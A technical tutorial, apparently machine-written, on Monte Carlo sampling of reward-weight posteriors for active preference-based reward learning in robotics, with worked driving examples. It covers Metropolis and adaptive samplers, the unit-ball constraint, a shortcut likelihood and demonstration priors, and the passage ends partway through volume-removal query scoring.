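# Sampling-based reward posteriors for active preference queries in robotics

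## The reward weights, the answer model and the posterior to be sampled

Active preference-based reward learning teaches a robot what a person wants by showing the person two or more candidate motions and asking which is best. Software uses each answer to update a probability distribution over reward functions, which are formulas that score motions, and then uses the distribution to choose the next question. Because the distribution has no convenient formula, robotics programs usually represent it as a set of a hundred or a thousand sampled reward functions, in which more probable functions appear more often.

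Suppose a self-driving car is on a highway with another vehicle close by, and its software has no record of whether the passenger would rather hold speed and pass near that vehicle or slow down and leave room. The software shows two short simulated drives, one of each kind, and the passenger picks the slower one. Reward functions that score speed far above clearance become less probable, those that favour clearance become more probable, and the software searches for a new pair of drives that the still probable reward functions rank differently. Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2021) organise *APReL*, a software library for this kind of learning, around this loop of query, answer and update. They explain that the choice of query matters because a comparison between a car that speeds up at an intersection and one that slows down yields at most one bit of information.

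Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, applied this formulation to driving. They favoured comparisons because people struggle to demonstrate some motions, such as an aggressive driving manoeuvre or anything involving a many-jointed arm, and struggle even more to rate a motion numerically. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, cite research suggesting that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they do. If so, a car that perfectly copied its passenger's demonstrations would still not drive as the passenger wants.

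### Trajectories, features and weights

A trajectory, written $\xi$, is a sequence of states and actions over a fixed stretch of time. In the driving simulator of Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, the car receives steering and acceleration commands five times and holds each for ten time steps. A feature function $\Phi$ boils such a sequence down to $d$ numbers. Their driving task has four, each an average over the trajectory:

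- $\exp(-30\,d_1^2)$, where $d_1$ is the distance to the nearest lane centre, so that a well-centred car scores near 1;
- $(v-1)^2$, where $v$ is the car's speed;
- $\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the car's heading and the road;
- $\exp(-7\,d_2^2-3\,d_3^2)$, where $d_2$ and $d_3$ are the horizontal and vertical distances to the other car, so that a near-collision scores near 1.

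The reward of a trajectory is a weighted sum of its features,

$$R(\xi)=w\cdot\Phi(\xi),$$

and the reward weights $w$ are the unknown. A passenger who dislikes close passes has a negative weight on the fourth feature. The designer fixes $\Phi$ in advance, which is a real limitation: if no feature measures harsh braking, no number of answers will reveal that the passenger hates it.

People differ in $w$, even on a task as conventional as driving. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, collected answers from ten people and found that most of the learned driving weights were close together after 150 queries. The two exceptions were a person who preferred a collision to leaving the road and another who regarded some collisions as near misses that were acceptable to keep speed.

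*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) notes that earlier work on choosing queries by information gain used only low-dimensional reward models, such as linear ones. Robotics papers from 2026 still start from the linear form $w\cdot\Phi$. Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *CRED*, use it for a delivery robot that must trade path length against terrain, and Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, use it for an arm that carries a cup of coffee past a laptop and a person.

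With two options, only the feature difference matters:

$$\psi=\Phi(\xi_A)-\Phi(\xi_B),\qquad R(\xi_A)-R(\xi_B)=w\cdot\psi.$$

The person prefers A if $w\cdot\psi$ is positive and B if it is negative. Each query defines a plane through the origin of weight space, perpendicular to $\psi$, and the answer of a person who never made mistakes would reveal which side of the plane $w$ lies on.

### The answer model

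People do make mistakes, mostly when the options are close. The usual answer model therefore gives each answer a probability that depends on the size of the reward gap:

$$P(A\mid w)=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-w\cdot\psi)}.$$

This is the logistic function. The log-odds in favour of A equal $w\cdot\psi$, and the two answers are equally likely when the gap is zero.

For example, suppose there are two features, speed kept and room left to the other car, and a query has $\psi=(2,-2)$, which means drive A keeps two more units of speed and drive B leaves two more units of room. Here are four candidate weight vectors.

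| Sample | $w$ | Person it describes | $w\cdot\psi$ | $P(A\mid w)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (0.9, 0.1) | cares mostly about speed | 1.6 | 0.832 |
| b | (0.6, 0.6) | cares equally about both | 0 | 0.5 |
| c | (0.1, 0.9) | cares mostly about room | −1.6 | 0.168 |
| d | (−0.5, 0.7) | dislikes speed, wants room | −2.4 | 0.083 |

For a query $Q$ of $K$ trajectories the logistic function becomes a softmax, in which each option's probability is its exponentiated reward divided by the total:

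$$P(\xi_k\mid Q,w)=\frac{\exp(w\cdot\Phi(\xi_k))}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(w\cdot\Phi(\xi_j))}.$$

With $K=2$ this is the logistic model again. With more options, the softmax is known to treat near-duplicates oddly. Suppose A and B are equally good, so each has probability one half, and the designer adds a third trajectory nearly identical to A. The softmax then gives each of the three a probability of one third, whereas one would expect B to keep its half and the two copies of A to split the other half.

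Forcing a choice between near-identical drives also seems a bit silly, so both papers by Bıyık and colleagues offer an "About Equal" button for two-option queries. It needs one more parameter, $\delta\ge 0$, the smallest difference that the person can perceive:

$$P(A\mid w)=\frac{1}{1+\exp(\delta-w\cdot\psi)},\qquad P(B\mid w)=\frac{1}{1+\exp(\delta+w\cdot\psi)},$$

$$P(\text{equal}\mid w)=(e^{2\delta}-1)\,P(A\mid w)\,P(B\mid w).$$

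The three probabilities sum to one, and at $\delta=0$ the button disappears. Both papers set $\delta=1$ in their experiments. For sample b this gives 0.269 for each drive and 0.462 for "About Equal"; for sample a it gives 0.646 for A, 0.069 for B and 0.285 for the button. A designer rarely knows $\delta$ for a given person. In simulations where it varied between 0 and 2 and the learner had to infer it, Bıyık and colleagues still found that learning went faster with the button than without. (Their simulated people answered according to this very model, so the result says little about real people whose hesitation follows some other pattern.)

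Merker and colleagues give each feature its own multiplier inside the exponentials. Setting a multiplier to zero means assuming that the person ignored that feature when answering.

### What the unit ball fixes

Multiplying $w$ by any positive number $c$ doesn't change the sign of $w\cdot\psi$, so the preferred option in every query stays the same, but the answer probabilities change. Halving sample a lowers its probability of choosing A from 0.832 to 0.690, and doubling the sample instead raises it to 0.961. The direction of $w$ therefore determines which option the person prefers, while its length determines how reliably they choose it, from close to guessing when $w$ is short to nearly always picking the better option when it is long.

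Most of this literature restricts $w$ to the unit ball, $\lVert w\rVert\le 1$. Bıyık and Sadigh justify this by the fact that $w$ and $cw$ give the same preferences, and Tung and colleagues say that it is for uniqueness. But the ball does not make $w$ unique, since (0.3, 0.3) and sample b both lie inside it and rank every pair of trajectories alike. Restricting $w$ to the surface of the ball, $\lVert w\rVert=1$, would leave one vector per preference.

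The ball caps the length of the weight vector, which sets a minimum level of noise in the answers. The reward gap can never exceed $\lVert\psi\rVert$, which is 2.83 in the example, so no permitted weight vector gives A a probability above 0.944. The cap also makes a uniform prior possible. Without it, if some direction in weight space agreed with every answer so far, moving further in that direction would only make those answers more probable. The likelihood would never fall to zero, so under a flat prior the posterior would have infinite total mass and would not be a valid probability distribution.

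A uniform prior on the ball favors less noisy answers, because it puts most of its probability on long weight vectors. Volume grows as the $d$-th power of the radius, so with four features about 94% of the prior probability is on weight vectors longer than one half.

The meaning of the unit ball also depends on the units of the features, because doubling every feature has the same effect on the answers as doubling $w$. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık and colleagues rescale each feature to unit variance under random driving, which at least makes the convention repeatable. They also mention a temperature parameter $\beta$ that multiplies all rewards, so setting $\beta=2$ with the unit ball is equivalent to using a ball of radius 2. A designer who leaves $\beta$ at 1 without checking the feature scales is therefore assuming a noise level they did not choose.

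The cap can also reduce performance. In Merker and colleagues' simulations, the robot told the person which poorly taught features to attend to, and the answers then depended only on those features. As answers accumulated, the weights on those features grew, and because the total length could not exceed 1, the weights on features that earlier demonstrations had taught well shrank. With one poorly taught feature, performance peaked after a few queries and then declined, because the answers carried no information about how to weight the two groups of features against each other.

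### The posterior and its missing integral

After $n$ answers $q_1,\dots,q_n$ to queries $Q_1,\dots,Q_n$, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(w\mid q_1,\dots,q_n)=\frac{1}{Z}\;p(w)\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(q_i\mid Q_i,w),$$

with $p(w)$ the prior and $Z$ the constant that makes the whole integrate to one. The product form assumes that each answer depends only on the current query and on $w$. Fatigue, or a change of mind halfway through, falls outside it. The formula also works one step at a time: multiply the current posterior by the probability of the newest answer and renormalise.

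The prior is often uniform on the ball, but it can also incorporate demonstrations. Bıyık and colleagues multiply the uniform prior by $\exp(\beta^D\,w\cdot\sum\Phi(\xi^D))$, where $\xi^D$ are the demonstrations and $\beta^D$ sets how much to trust them. In simulated driving, one demonstration and 10 queries gave the same accuracy as 30 queries without a demonstration. On a simulated Fetch robot arm, where good demonstrations are hard to give, three demonstrations helped less than one because poor demonstrations concentrate the prior in the wrong place.

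The trouble is $Z$. With a uniform prior and two-option queries it is, up to the constant prior density,

$$\int_{\lVert w\rVert\le 1}\;\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{1+\exp(-I_i\,w\cdot\psi_i)}\;dw,$$

where $I_i$ is $+1$ if the person chose A and $-1$ if B. For a single answer there is a trick: flipping the sign of $w$ swaps the two answers and leaves the ball unchanged, so the integral is exactly half the ball's volume. The trick fails at the second answer. Each factor varies along its own direction $\psi_i$, the factors do not merge into a simpler function of the same kind (as Gaussians would), and no general formula for the integral exists. A grid would do for two features. At 50 points per axis it needs about 6 million points for four features and about $10^{17}$ for ten.

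And the software needs more than the height of the posterior at one point. To judge a candidate query it must know how probable each answer is given everything learned so far, and that is an average over the posterior:

$$P(A\mid Q)=\int P(A\mid Q,w)\,p(w\mid q_1,\dots,q_n)\,dw\;\approx\;\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}P(A\mid Q,w_m),$$

where $w_1,\dots,w_M$ are samples from the posterior. Treat a, b, c and d as four equally weighted samples and the estimate is $(0.832+0.5+0.168+0.083)/4=0.396$.

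Using the mean of the four samples, (0.275, 0.575), as a single best guess gives 0.354. The error in the prediction is modest, but losing the spread among the samples matters more. We would learn almost nothing from a query on which all four samples gave 0.396, since either answer would fit all four equally well, whereas this query separates a from d sharply. This is why volume removal and information gain, the two standard query scores, both use averages over the samples. These averages also have to be quick to compute. Bıyık and Sadigh kept 1,000 samples and a pool of 500,000 candidate pairs, so one pass over the pool requires computing half a billion answer probabilities.

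### Log-concavity

The posterior is log-concave, which means that its logarithm never curves upward along any straight line. It therefore has a single peak and convex level sets, so if two weight vectors both have at least a given density, every point on the segment between them does too.

With a uniform prior and logistic answers, the log posterior is, up to a constant, the log prior plus one term for each answer. The term for one answer is $-\log(1+e^{-z})$ with $z=I\,w\cdot\psi$. Its second derivative in $z$ is $-s(1-s)$, where $s$ is the probability of the answer that the person gave. This is always negative, so the term is concave in $z$, and it is also concave in $w$ because $z$ is linear in $w$. The log prior is constant inside the ball and minus infinity outside, which is concave because the ball is convex. A sum of concave functions is concave, so the log posterior is concave.

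The same argument covers the variants above. The log of a softmax is a linear function minus a convex one, the "About Equal" probability is a constant times two logistic factors, and the demonstration prior adds only a linear term to the log posterior. To speed up sampling, Bıyık and Sadigh replace the logistic probability with $\min(1,\exp(I\,w\cdot\psi))$. The argument covers this too, because the log of the replacement is the smaller of zero and a linear function.

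The single peak can have a flat top. If someone answers A and later B to the same query, all $w$ with $w\cdot\psi=0$ fit best, and they form a slice through the ball. If some direction agrees with all the answers, the peak is on the ball's surface, because lengthening $w$ in that direction always improves the fit.

Sadigh and colleagues worked with a log-concave distribution in 2017 and bounded the number of queries needed for convergence. The proof of log-concavity fails if $\beta$ is learned together with $w$, because $\beta\,w\cdot\psi$ is then a product of two unknowns. It also fails if the ball is replaced with its surface, which is not a convex set. Where log-concavity holds, the posterior has no separate second peak that a Metropolis sampler could miss. This sampler is a random walk that uses only ratios of posterior densities, so it doesn't need the normalizing constant $Z$.

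## Drawing reward weights with a Metropolis sampler

The simplest way to sample the posterior is rejection sampling, which draws $w$ uniformly from the unit ball and keeps it with probability equal to the likelihood of the answers so far. The kept vectors are independent draws from the posterior. After one answer, half of the draws are kept. A well-chosen query splits the remaining probability about evenly, so each further answer roughly halves that share, leaving about one draw in a million after 20 answers. A Metropolis sampler avoids most of this waste by trying new vectors close to the last one it kept.

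### One step of the walk

Write $\ell(w)$ for the logarithm of the unnormalised posterior. Under a uniform prior it is, up to a constant, a sum with one term per answer:

$$\ell(w)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(q_i\mid Q_i,w).$$

The algorithm then runs as follows.

1. Start at any $w$ inside the ball and compute $\ell(w)$.
2. Propose $w'=w+\sigma z$, where $z$ holds $d$ independent standard normal numbers and $\sigma$ is the step size.
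3. If $\lVert w'\rVert>1$, reject $w'$ and go to line 5.
4. Compute $\ell(w')$, draw $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1, and accept $w'$ if $\log u<\ell(w')-\ell(w)$.
5. After an acceptance, record $w'$ and make it the current point. After a rejection, record the old $w$ once more.
6. Return to line 2.

Suppose the person chose drive A in the query with $\psi=(2,-2)$, and the walk is at sample b, (0.6, 0.6), where the likelihood is 0.5. The sampler proposes (0.7, 0.4), which has length 0.81 and is therefore inside the ball. There $w\cdot\psi=0.6$, so the likelihood is 0.646. The difference in logarithms is +0.256, and since $\log u$ is never positive, the sampler always accepts this move. If the walk were at (0.7, 0.4) and the sampler proposed (0.6, 0.6), the difference would be −0.256, and the sampler would accept with probability $e^{-0.256}=0.774$.

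The sampler uses logarithms because the likelihood is a product of many numbers below one. A weight vector that gives every answer a probability of one half has likelihood $2^{-150}$ after 150 answers. Single-precision arithmetic rounds this to zero, and the ratio of two such zeros is undefined. The sum of the logarithms is about −104, which single precision can represent.

Changing line 3 so that the software redraws until a proposal lands inside the ball would bias the samples. With four features and a step size of 0.49, 62% of proposals from the centre of the ball land inside it, but only 22% of proposals from a point on the surface do. The correct algorithm repeats the current point after each failed proposal, so the walk stays near the surface long enough to make up for how rarely it gets there. Redrawing removes these repeats, which leaves points on the surface underrepresented by a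 factor of 2.8 relative to the centre. The samples then include too few long weight vectors, making the person look noisier than they are.

### Why the normalising constant cancels

The recorded sequence is a Markov chain because each point depends only on the one before it. The chain has the posterior as its stationary distribution if it satisfies detailed balance. According to TU Delft's *Markov chain Monte Carlo sampling*, this condition requires the probability of being at $w$ and moving to $w'$ to equal the probability of being at $w'$ and moving to $w$.

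To see that the algorithm meets the condition, imagine a huge crowd of walkers already spread out according to the posterior $p$, and take two points with $p(w')\ge p(w)$. A normal step from $w$ to $w'$ is exactly as probable as the reverse step, so call both probabilities $g$. The sampler accepts every uphill proposal, which gives an upward flow of $p(w)\,g$. It accepts a downhill proposal with probability $p(w)/p(w')$, which gives a downward flow of

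$$p(w')\cdot g\cdot\frac{p(w)}{p(w')}=p(w)\,g.$$

The flows in the two directions are equal. In the worked step they are $0.5\times1$ and $0.646\times0.774$, both 0.5 (times $g$). Because the flows balance between every pair of points, the posterior is stationary, meaning that a step of the chain leaves it unchanged. A normally distributed step can reach any part of the ball, so the chain approaches the posterior from any start.

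The algorithm uses the posterior only in the ratio $p(w')/p(w)$. The integral $Z$ and the constant density of the uniform prior appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so they cancel. Any factor that depends on $w$ must be kept, which will matter for demonstrations.

### Step size, burn-in and thinning

Detailed balance holds for every step size, but some step sizes are useless in practice. With $\sigma=0.01$ the sampler accepts nearly every proposal but barely moves. With four features, the uniform prior has a standard deviation of 0.41 along each axis. A random walk covers a distance proportional to the square root of the number of steps, so drifting that far along one axis takes about 1,700 steps. With a very large $\sigma$, nearly every proposal leaves the ball or lands somewhere improbable, and the chain records the same point repeatedly.

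According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *MCMC Tutorial*, a very low acceptance rate means the chain is getting stuck, and a very high one means it is sampling inefficiently. For Gaussian targets, the theoretically best rate is about 44% in one dimension and falls towards 23% as the number of dimensions grows.

The software discards the initial stretch of the chain, called burn-in, because it still reflects the starting point. The centre of the ball is an untypical starting point, even though it looks neutral, because most of the prior probability lies far from it.

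Thinning means keeping only every $k$-th point. Consecutive points are close together, so a thousand of them hold much less information than a thousand independent draws. If the correlation between points is multiplied by 0.95 with each step, the variance of an average over consecutive points is $(1+0.95)/(1-0.95)=39$ times what independent draws would give, so a thousand points are equivalent to about 26 independent draws. Keeping only every 60th point reduces the correlation between neighbouring kept points to 0.046. A thousand kept points are then equivalent to about 900 independent draws, but they require 60,000 steps.

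Thinning mostly makes sense here, although statisticians often advise against it because the discarded points contain some information. Scoring queries with a sample takes far more computation than drawing it. After 150 answers, each step of the chain requires 150 answer probabilities, so the 60 steps behind each kept point require 9,000. Scoring the pool of 500,000 candidate pairs that Bıyık and Sadigh used requires 500,000 answer probabilities for every kept point. Thinning therefore adds less than 2% to the computation and makes each kept point more informative.

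Papers report few of their sampler settings. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) drew 1,000 samples with an adaptive version of the algorithm, and Bıyık, Anari and Sadigh did the same in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024). The 2018 paper does not give a burn-in length or a thinning interval. The paper in which Bıyık and colleagues present the APReL library omits both of these and the sample count. APReL's *Example*, a tutorial that teaches a simulated car to climb a hill from ten answers, creates the posterior from a model of the person, an empty list of data and a random weight vector. It sets no sampler options, so a user who follows it gets the library's defaults.

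In the tutorial's output, APReL's estimate after ten answers is (−0.285, 0.729, 0.622), which has length 1 to six decimal places. The plain average of differing vectors in the unit ball is always shorter than 1, so the library must rescale its estimate. Rescaling doesn't affect choices between trajectories, but it removes the information about how reliably the person answers.

### Letting the chain set its own steps

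A fixed step size works poorly here because each answer narrows the posterior, so a $\sigma$ that suited the third query is too large by the fiftieth. The posterior also narrows unevenly. If ten answers have pinned down the trade-off between speed and room but left the weight on lane-keeping uncertain, the posterior might be 0.05 wide in one direction and 0.4 wide in another. Proposals with equal spread in every direction need steps small enough for the narrow direction, and the walk then takes roughly $(0.4/0.05)^2=64$ accepted steps to cross the wide one.

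Haario, Saksman and Tamminen (2001), in *An adaptive Metropolis algorithm*, compute the proposal from the chain's own history. The first $t_0$ steps use a covariance matrix $C_0$ that the user guesses. After that the proposal is a Gaussian centred on the current point with covariance

$$C_t=s_d\,\mathrm{cov}(w^{(0)},\dots,w^{(t-1)})+s_d\,\varepsilon\,I,\qquad s_d=\frac{2.4^2}{d},$$

where $w^{(0)},\dots,w^{(t-1)}$ are all the points recorded so far, repeats included, $\varepsilon$ is a tiny positive constant and $I$ is the identity matrix. Proposals now stretch along the directions in which the posterior is wide. The software doesn't have to go back over the history at each step, because the new mean and covariance follow from the old ones and the latest point. It can also update the covariance only every so many steps to save time.

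The factor $s_d$ comes from theory for Gaussian targets. With four features it is 1.44, so the steps are 1.2 times as wide as the posterior in every direction. Our posterior is not Gaussian, and before any answers arrive it is uniform over a ball, but the rule still works reasonably well there. Each coordinate of a uniform draw from the four-dimensional ball has variance 1/6, which gives a step size of 0.49. About two-thirds of proposals then fall outside the ball, and the sampler accepts the rest, so the acceptance rate is about 32%.

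Adaptation needs a proof of its own, because the next point now depends on the whole history and detailed balance no longer settles the matter. Haario and colleagues prove that averages over the chain converge to the right values if the target has bounded support, its density is bounded, and $\varepsilon>0$. The posterior on the unit ball qualifies, since the ball is bounded and no likelihood exceeds 1. (This is a benefit of the ball that papers on preference learning don't usually mention.)

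The proof uses two facts. First, the $\varepsilon I$ term stops the proposal from collapsing to a point or a plane, so at every step the chain has a fixed minimum chance of jumping to any given region. Second, because the covariance averages over the entire history, its change at step $t$ shrinks like $1/t$, so the sampler behaves more and more like an ordinary Metropolis sampler with a fixed proposal. An earlier version from the same group computed the covariance from a fixed number of recent points, so the adaptation never diminishes and the samples converge to a distribution slightly different from the target.

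Haario and colleagues found that, on single-peaked targets, their method performed at least about as well as traditional samplers given a nearly optimal proposal in advance. In *Examples of Adaptive MCMC*, Roberts and Rosenthal (2006) report simulations in which adaptive samplers, including Haario's, perform very well compared with non-adaptive ones, even in high dimensions.

The theorem guarantees the right answer in the limit but gives no convergence rate from which a designer could choose the run length. A cautious designer can adapt the covariance only during burn-in, so that every kept sample comes from an ordinary Metropolis chain. The posterior after the next answer will look much like the current one, so the covariance of the current samples is a far better choice of $C_0$ than a multiple of the identity.

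### The shortcut likelihood and what it loses

To make each step cheaper, Bıyık and Sadigh replaced the logistic likelihood with

$$\tilde P(q\mid w)=\min(1,\exp(z)),\qquad z=I\,w\cdot\psi,$$

where $z$ is positive if $w$ agrees with the answer. Their 2024 paper with Anari still does so. In logarithms the replacement is just the smaller of 0 and $z$, which saves an exponential and a logarithm per answer. Here are both likelihoods for the four weight vectors of the running example, after the person has chosen A.

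| Sample | $z$ | Logistic | $\min(1,e^z)$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1.6 | 0.832 | 1 | 1.20 |
| b | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| c | −1.6 | 0.168 | 0.202 | 1.20 |
| d | −2.4 | 0.083 | 0.091 | 1.09 |

The ratio of the shortcut to the logistic likelihood is $1+e^{-|z|}$, so the shortcut always lies between one and two times the logistic value. Both functions are log-concave. The approximation is mild for a single answer, but it gives samples a and b the same likelihood, even though a predicted the answer with 83% confidence and b had no preference. In the worked step from (0.6, 0.6) to (0.7, 0.4), the acceptance ratio under the shortcut is 1 in both directions, and the walk moves freely among all weight vectors that agree with the answer.

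Using the shortcut is equivalent to using the correct logistic likelihood and multiplying the prior by $1+e^{-|w\cdot\psi|}$ for each query, because this factor is the same whether the person chose A or B. The factor is largest for weight vectors that make the query a tie. Asking a question therefore shifts belief towards the person being indifferent about it, even before they answer. After $n$ questions, the relative shift between two weight vectors can reach a factor of $2^n$.

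The extreme case is $w=0$, which describes someone with no preferences. It makes $z=0$ for every query, so its shortcut likelihood is 1, the maximum, whatever the person answers. Any other vector that agrees with every answer also has likelihood 1, so when such vectors exist, the samples spread over the whole cone of them. But once the answers contradict each other, so that no vector agrees with them all, zero becomes the single most probable weight vector.

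What happens after many answers from a real, somewhat inconsistent person? Write $L(u)$ for the total amount by which a direction $u$ of unit length disagrees with the answers, that is, the sum of $-z$ over the answers it gets wrong. A vector of length $r$ in that direction has shortcut likelihood $e^{-rL(u)}$. Adding up over all lengths gives the probability of the direction itself, and once $L(u)$ is large for every direction the result is

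$$\tilde p(u)\;\propto\;\int_0^1 r^{d-1}e^{-rL(u)}\,dr\;\approx\;\frac{(d-1)!}{L(u)^d}.$$

Doubling the number of answers roughly doubles $L$ in every direction, and this factor cancels when we normalise. The posterior over directions therefore stops getting narrower, and more answers only shrink the sampled vectors towards zero.

In a simulation with two features, a person whose weight vector has length 1 answers random queries by the logistic model, and the queries' feature differences are normal with standard deviation 2. The shortcut posterior for the angle $\theta$ between a sampled direction and the true one converges to a density proportional to $1/(1-0.76\cos\theta)^2$. It puts 37% of the probability more than 30 degrees from the true direction, both after a hundred answers and after ten thousand. With the logistic likelihood, the standard deviation of the angle is about 7 degrees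 after a hundred answers and under 1 degree after ten thousand.

Bıyık and Sadigh's experiments were unlikely to reveal this. They measured success by the cosine between the true weight vector and the mean of the samples, which ignores the samples' spread and length. In the simulation above, the mean still points the right way because the errors on either side cancel. Also, the simulated person never made a mistake in any of Bıyık and Sadigh's simulated tasks except an artificial linear system, and the shortcut posterior does keep narrowing when the answers are consistent.

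Query selection, however, depends on the posterior's spread. A learner with a shortcut posterior keeps greatly overestimating its uncertainty about directions that the answers settled long ago. In the same paper's study with people, the posterior stayed wide after 150 answers for the two drivers who tolerated collisions, and for some participants in a ball-tossing task who weren't sure how to compare throws that landed between two baskets. The paper attributes the width in the tossing task to the participants' own uncertainty, which may be right. But under this likelihood, contradictory answers leave a width that further queries can't remove, so the plots can't show how much the people would have revealed under a better model.

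The time saved hardly justifies this. A chain of 60,000 steps with 150 answers requires computing nine million logistic terms, which should take an ordinary laptop about a second. The original paper reports about 79 seconds per query for its one-at-a-time method in driving, which includes a continuous search over trajectories as well as the sampling.

### Adding demonstrations

Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, combine demonstrations with comparisons, because yes-or-no feedback alone is a very inefficient way to determine a continuous function. In APReL's formulation each demonstration $\xi^D$ contributes a further likelihood factor to the prior:

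$$p_0(w)\;\propto\;p(w)\prod_{\xi^D}P(\xi^D\mid w).$$

The product assumes that the demonstrations are independent given $w$. The APReL paper also cites a proof by Bıyık and colleagues that the best order is demonstrations first and active queries afterwards. Intuitively, a demonstration is the same whenever the person gives it, but the software can choose better queries if it already has the information from the demonstrations.

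Adding demonstrations changes one line of the sampler. The exponential factor described earlier adds the term $\beta^D\,w\cdot\sum\Phi(\xi^D)$ to $\ell(w)$. The software sums the demonstrated features once, so each step needs one extra dot product however many demonstrations there are. Suppose the passenger has demonstrated one slow drive with features (1, 3), meaning low speed and plenty of room, and $\beta^D=1$. The move from (0.6, 0.6) to (0.7, 0.4) changes the new term by $0.1\times1-0.2\times3=-0.5$. The likelihood ratio falls from 1.291 to $1.291\times e^{-0.5}=0.783$, so the sampler now accepts this move about four times in five instead of always.

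There is a catch in the exponential factor. A proper softmax over everything the person could have demonstrated would be

$$P(\xi^D\mid w)=\frac{\exp(\beta^D\,w\cdot\Phi(\xi^D))}{\int\exp(\beta^D\,w\cdot\Phi(\xi))\,d\xi},$$

and its denominator depends on $w$. Unlike $Z$, it does not cancel in the Metropolis ratio. Computing it means integrating over all trajectories at every step of the chain, so the exponential factor simply leaves it out.

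The omission makes the result depend on where each feature's zero is set. Answers to comparisons depend only on feature differences, so adding 2 to the "room" feature of every trajectory does not affect them. But although nothing about the passenger has changed, this shift changes the demonstration's features to (1, 5) and lowers the acceptance probability in the example from 0.783 to 0.525.

Subtracting the average features of random trajectories corrects much of this error. For small weights, the logarithm of the denominator is approximately a constant plus $\beta^D\,w\cdot\bar\Phi$, where $\bar\Phi$ is the average over possible trajectories, so centring the features restores the largest missing term. The APReL tutorial subtracts each feature's mean over random trajectories and divides by its standard deviation, but describes this step as unnecessary, though sometimes helpful for speed.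 For comparisons alone, centring makes no difference, although rescaling does because the weights are restricted to the unit ball. When the prior includes demonstrations and the sampler omits the denominator, a designer should treat centring as required.

### Hit-and-run, Langevin and Hamiltonian samplers

Random-walk Metropolis is the plainest member of a large family. Hit-and-run removes the step size altogether. It picks a random direction, finds the whole chord of the ball through the current point in that direction, and draws the next point from the posterior restricted to the chord. From (0.6, 0.6) in the direction of the first axis, the chord runs from −0.8 to 0.8. The restricted density is log-concave in one variable, for which efficient exact methods exist. (Here the shortcut likelihood has a real advantage, because its logarithm along a chord consists of straight pieces, and a program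 can sample that by formula.)

A Langevin sampler shifts each proposal uphill. The gradient of the log posterior is

$$\nabla\ell(w)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-s_i)\,I_i\,\psi_i,$$

where $s_i$ is the probability that $w$ gives to the answer the person actually gave. Answers that $w$ already predicts well contribute little. At (0.6, 0.6), after the one answer A, the gradient is $0.5\times(2,-2)=(1,-1)$, towards more speed and less room. The sampler adds a small multiple of this to the current point, then adds noise, then applies an accept-or-reject test that corrects for the lopsided proposal. Without the test the samples are slightly wrong for any finite step.

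Hamiltonian Monte Carlo simulates a ball rolling over the landscape $-\ell(w)$ for many small steps and proposes its end point, so one proposal can cross the whole posterior. *Getting Started with Bayesian Statistics*, an introduction that uses the Stan software, calls it currently the most efficient and scalable Markov chain method for smooth densities. It describes random-walk Metropolis as simpler but much less efficient for all but the easiest problems.

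Sampling four reward weights from a log-concave posterior is probably one of the easiest sampling problems. For smooth targets made of $d$ similar independent parts, the number of steps in theory grows like $d$ for the random walk, $d^{1/3}$ for Langevin and $d^{1/4}$ for Hamiltonian sampling. At $d=4$ these powers are 4, 1.6 and 1.4, and the extra gradient computations in the last two methods offset much of the difference. At $d=1000$ they are 1,000, 10 and 5.6, which makes the random walk impractical.

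The unit ball also removes the smoothness that these methods rely on, because the density drops abruptly to zero outside it. When the posterior peaks on the surface of the ball, the gradient there points outwards. A Hamiltonian path that ends outside the ball is rejected, which wastes the gradient steps along it, unless the programmer makes paths reflect off the surface or changes coordinates. Hit-and-run handles the surface without difficulty, which makes it attractive for linear rewards, though the robotics papers discussed here use adaptive Metropolis where they name a sampler.

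Log-concavity helps all of these methods. Hit-and-run provably gets close to any log-concave density on a bounded convex set in a number of steps polynomial in $d$ (up to logarithmic factors), given a reasonable start and a target that isn't too elongated. No such guarantee exists for distributions with well-separated peaks, where a local walk can take exponentially long to find the second peak.

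In active learning the target changes with every answer, and here the start matters. For a Metropolis chain with a fixed proposal, a standard bound on the error after $t$ steps is

$$\text{error}\;\le\;\tfrac12\sqrt{\kappa}\,(1-\gamma)^t,$$

where the error is the largest mistake in the probability of any event, $\gamma$ measures how fast the chain converges, and $\kappa$ is the largest ratio between the density of the starting point and the target density. A chain that starts at one arbitrary point has no finite $\kappa$. A chain that starts from a sample of the previous posterior does, because one answer changes the density by a limited factor. By Bayes' rule the old density divided by the new one is $P(q\mid Q)/P(q\mid Q,w)$, and this is at most $1+e^{\lVert\psi\rVert}$. For the example query that comes to 17.9, so about $5.3/\gamma$ steps of burn-in bring the error below 1%.

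Asking queries in batches lengthens the burn-in only moderately. Bıyık and Sadigh asked ten questions before sampling again, and ten answers to queries like the example can raise $\kappa$ to as much as $17.9^{10}$, about 3.4 trillion. But $\kappa$ affects the burn-in only through its logarithm, so the bound rises to about $18/\gamma$ steps, roughly three and a half times the bound for one answer.

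## Scoring queries by volume removed

The software can use samples from the posterior to compare candidate queries. Sadigh and colleagues chose the query whose answer would remove the most probability from the space of reward weights, much as a good question in a guessing game rules out half of the remaining possibilities. This works well if the person answers decisively, but a query whose answer would provide no information can also get the maximum score.

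### From lost mass to a score

Let $p(w)$ be the current posterior, with a total mass of 1. When the person gives answer $q$, the software multiplies the density at each $w$ by $P(q\mid Q,w)$. This factor is below 1, so the density falls everywhere, and it falls most where $w$ made the answer improbable. Before the software renormalises, the missing mass is

$$\int p(w)\,\bigl(1-P(q\mid Q,w)\bigr)\,dw=1-\bar P(q).$$

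The volume removed is this missing mass, $1 - \bar P(q)$, where $\bar P(q)$ is the answer's average probability over the posterior, so less probable answers remove more volume. The software estimates $\bar P(q)$ from the $M$ samples as before.

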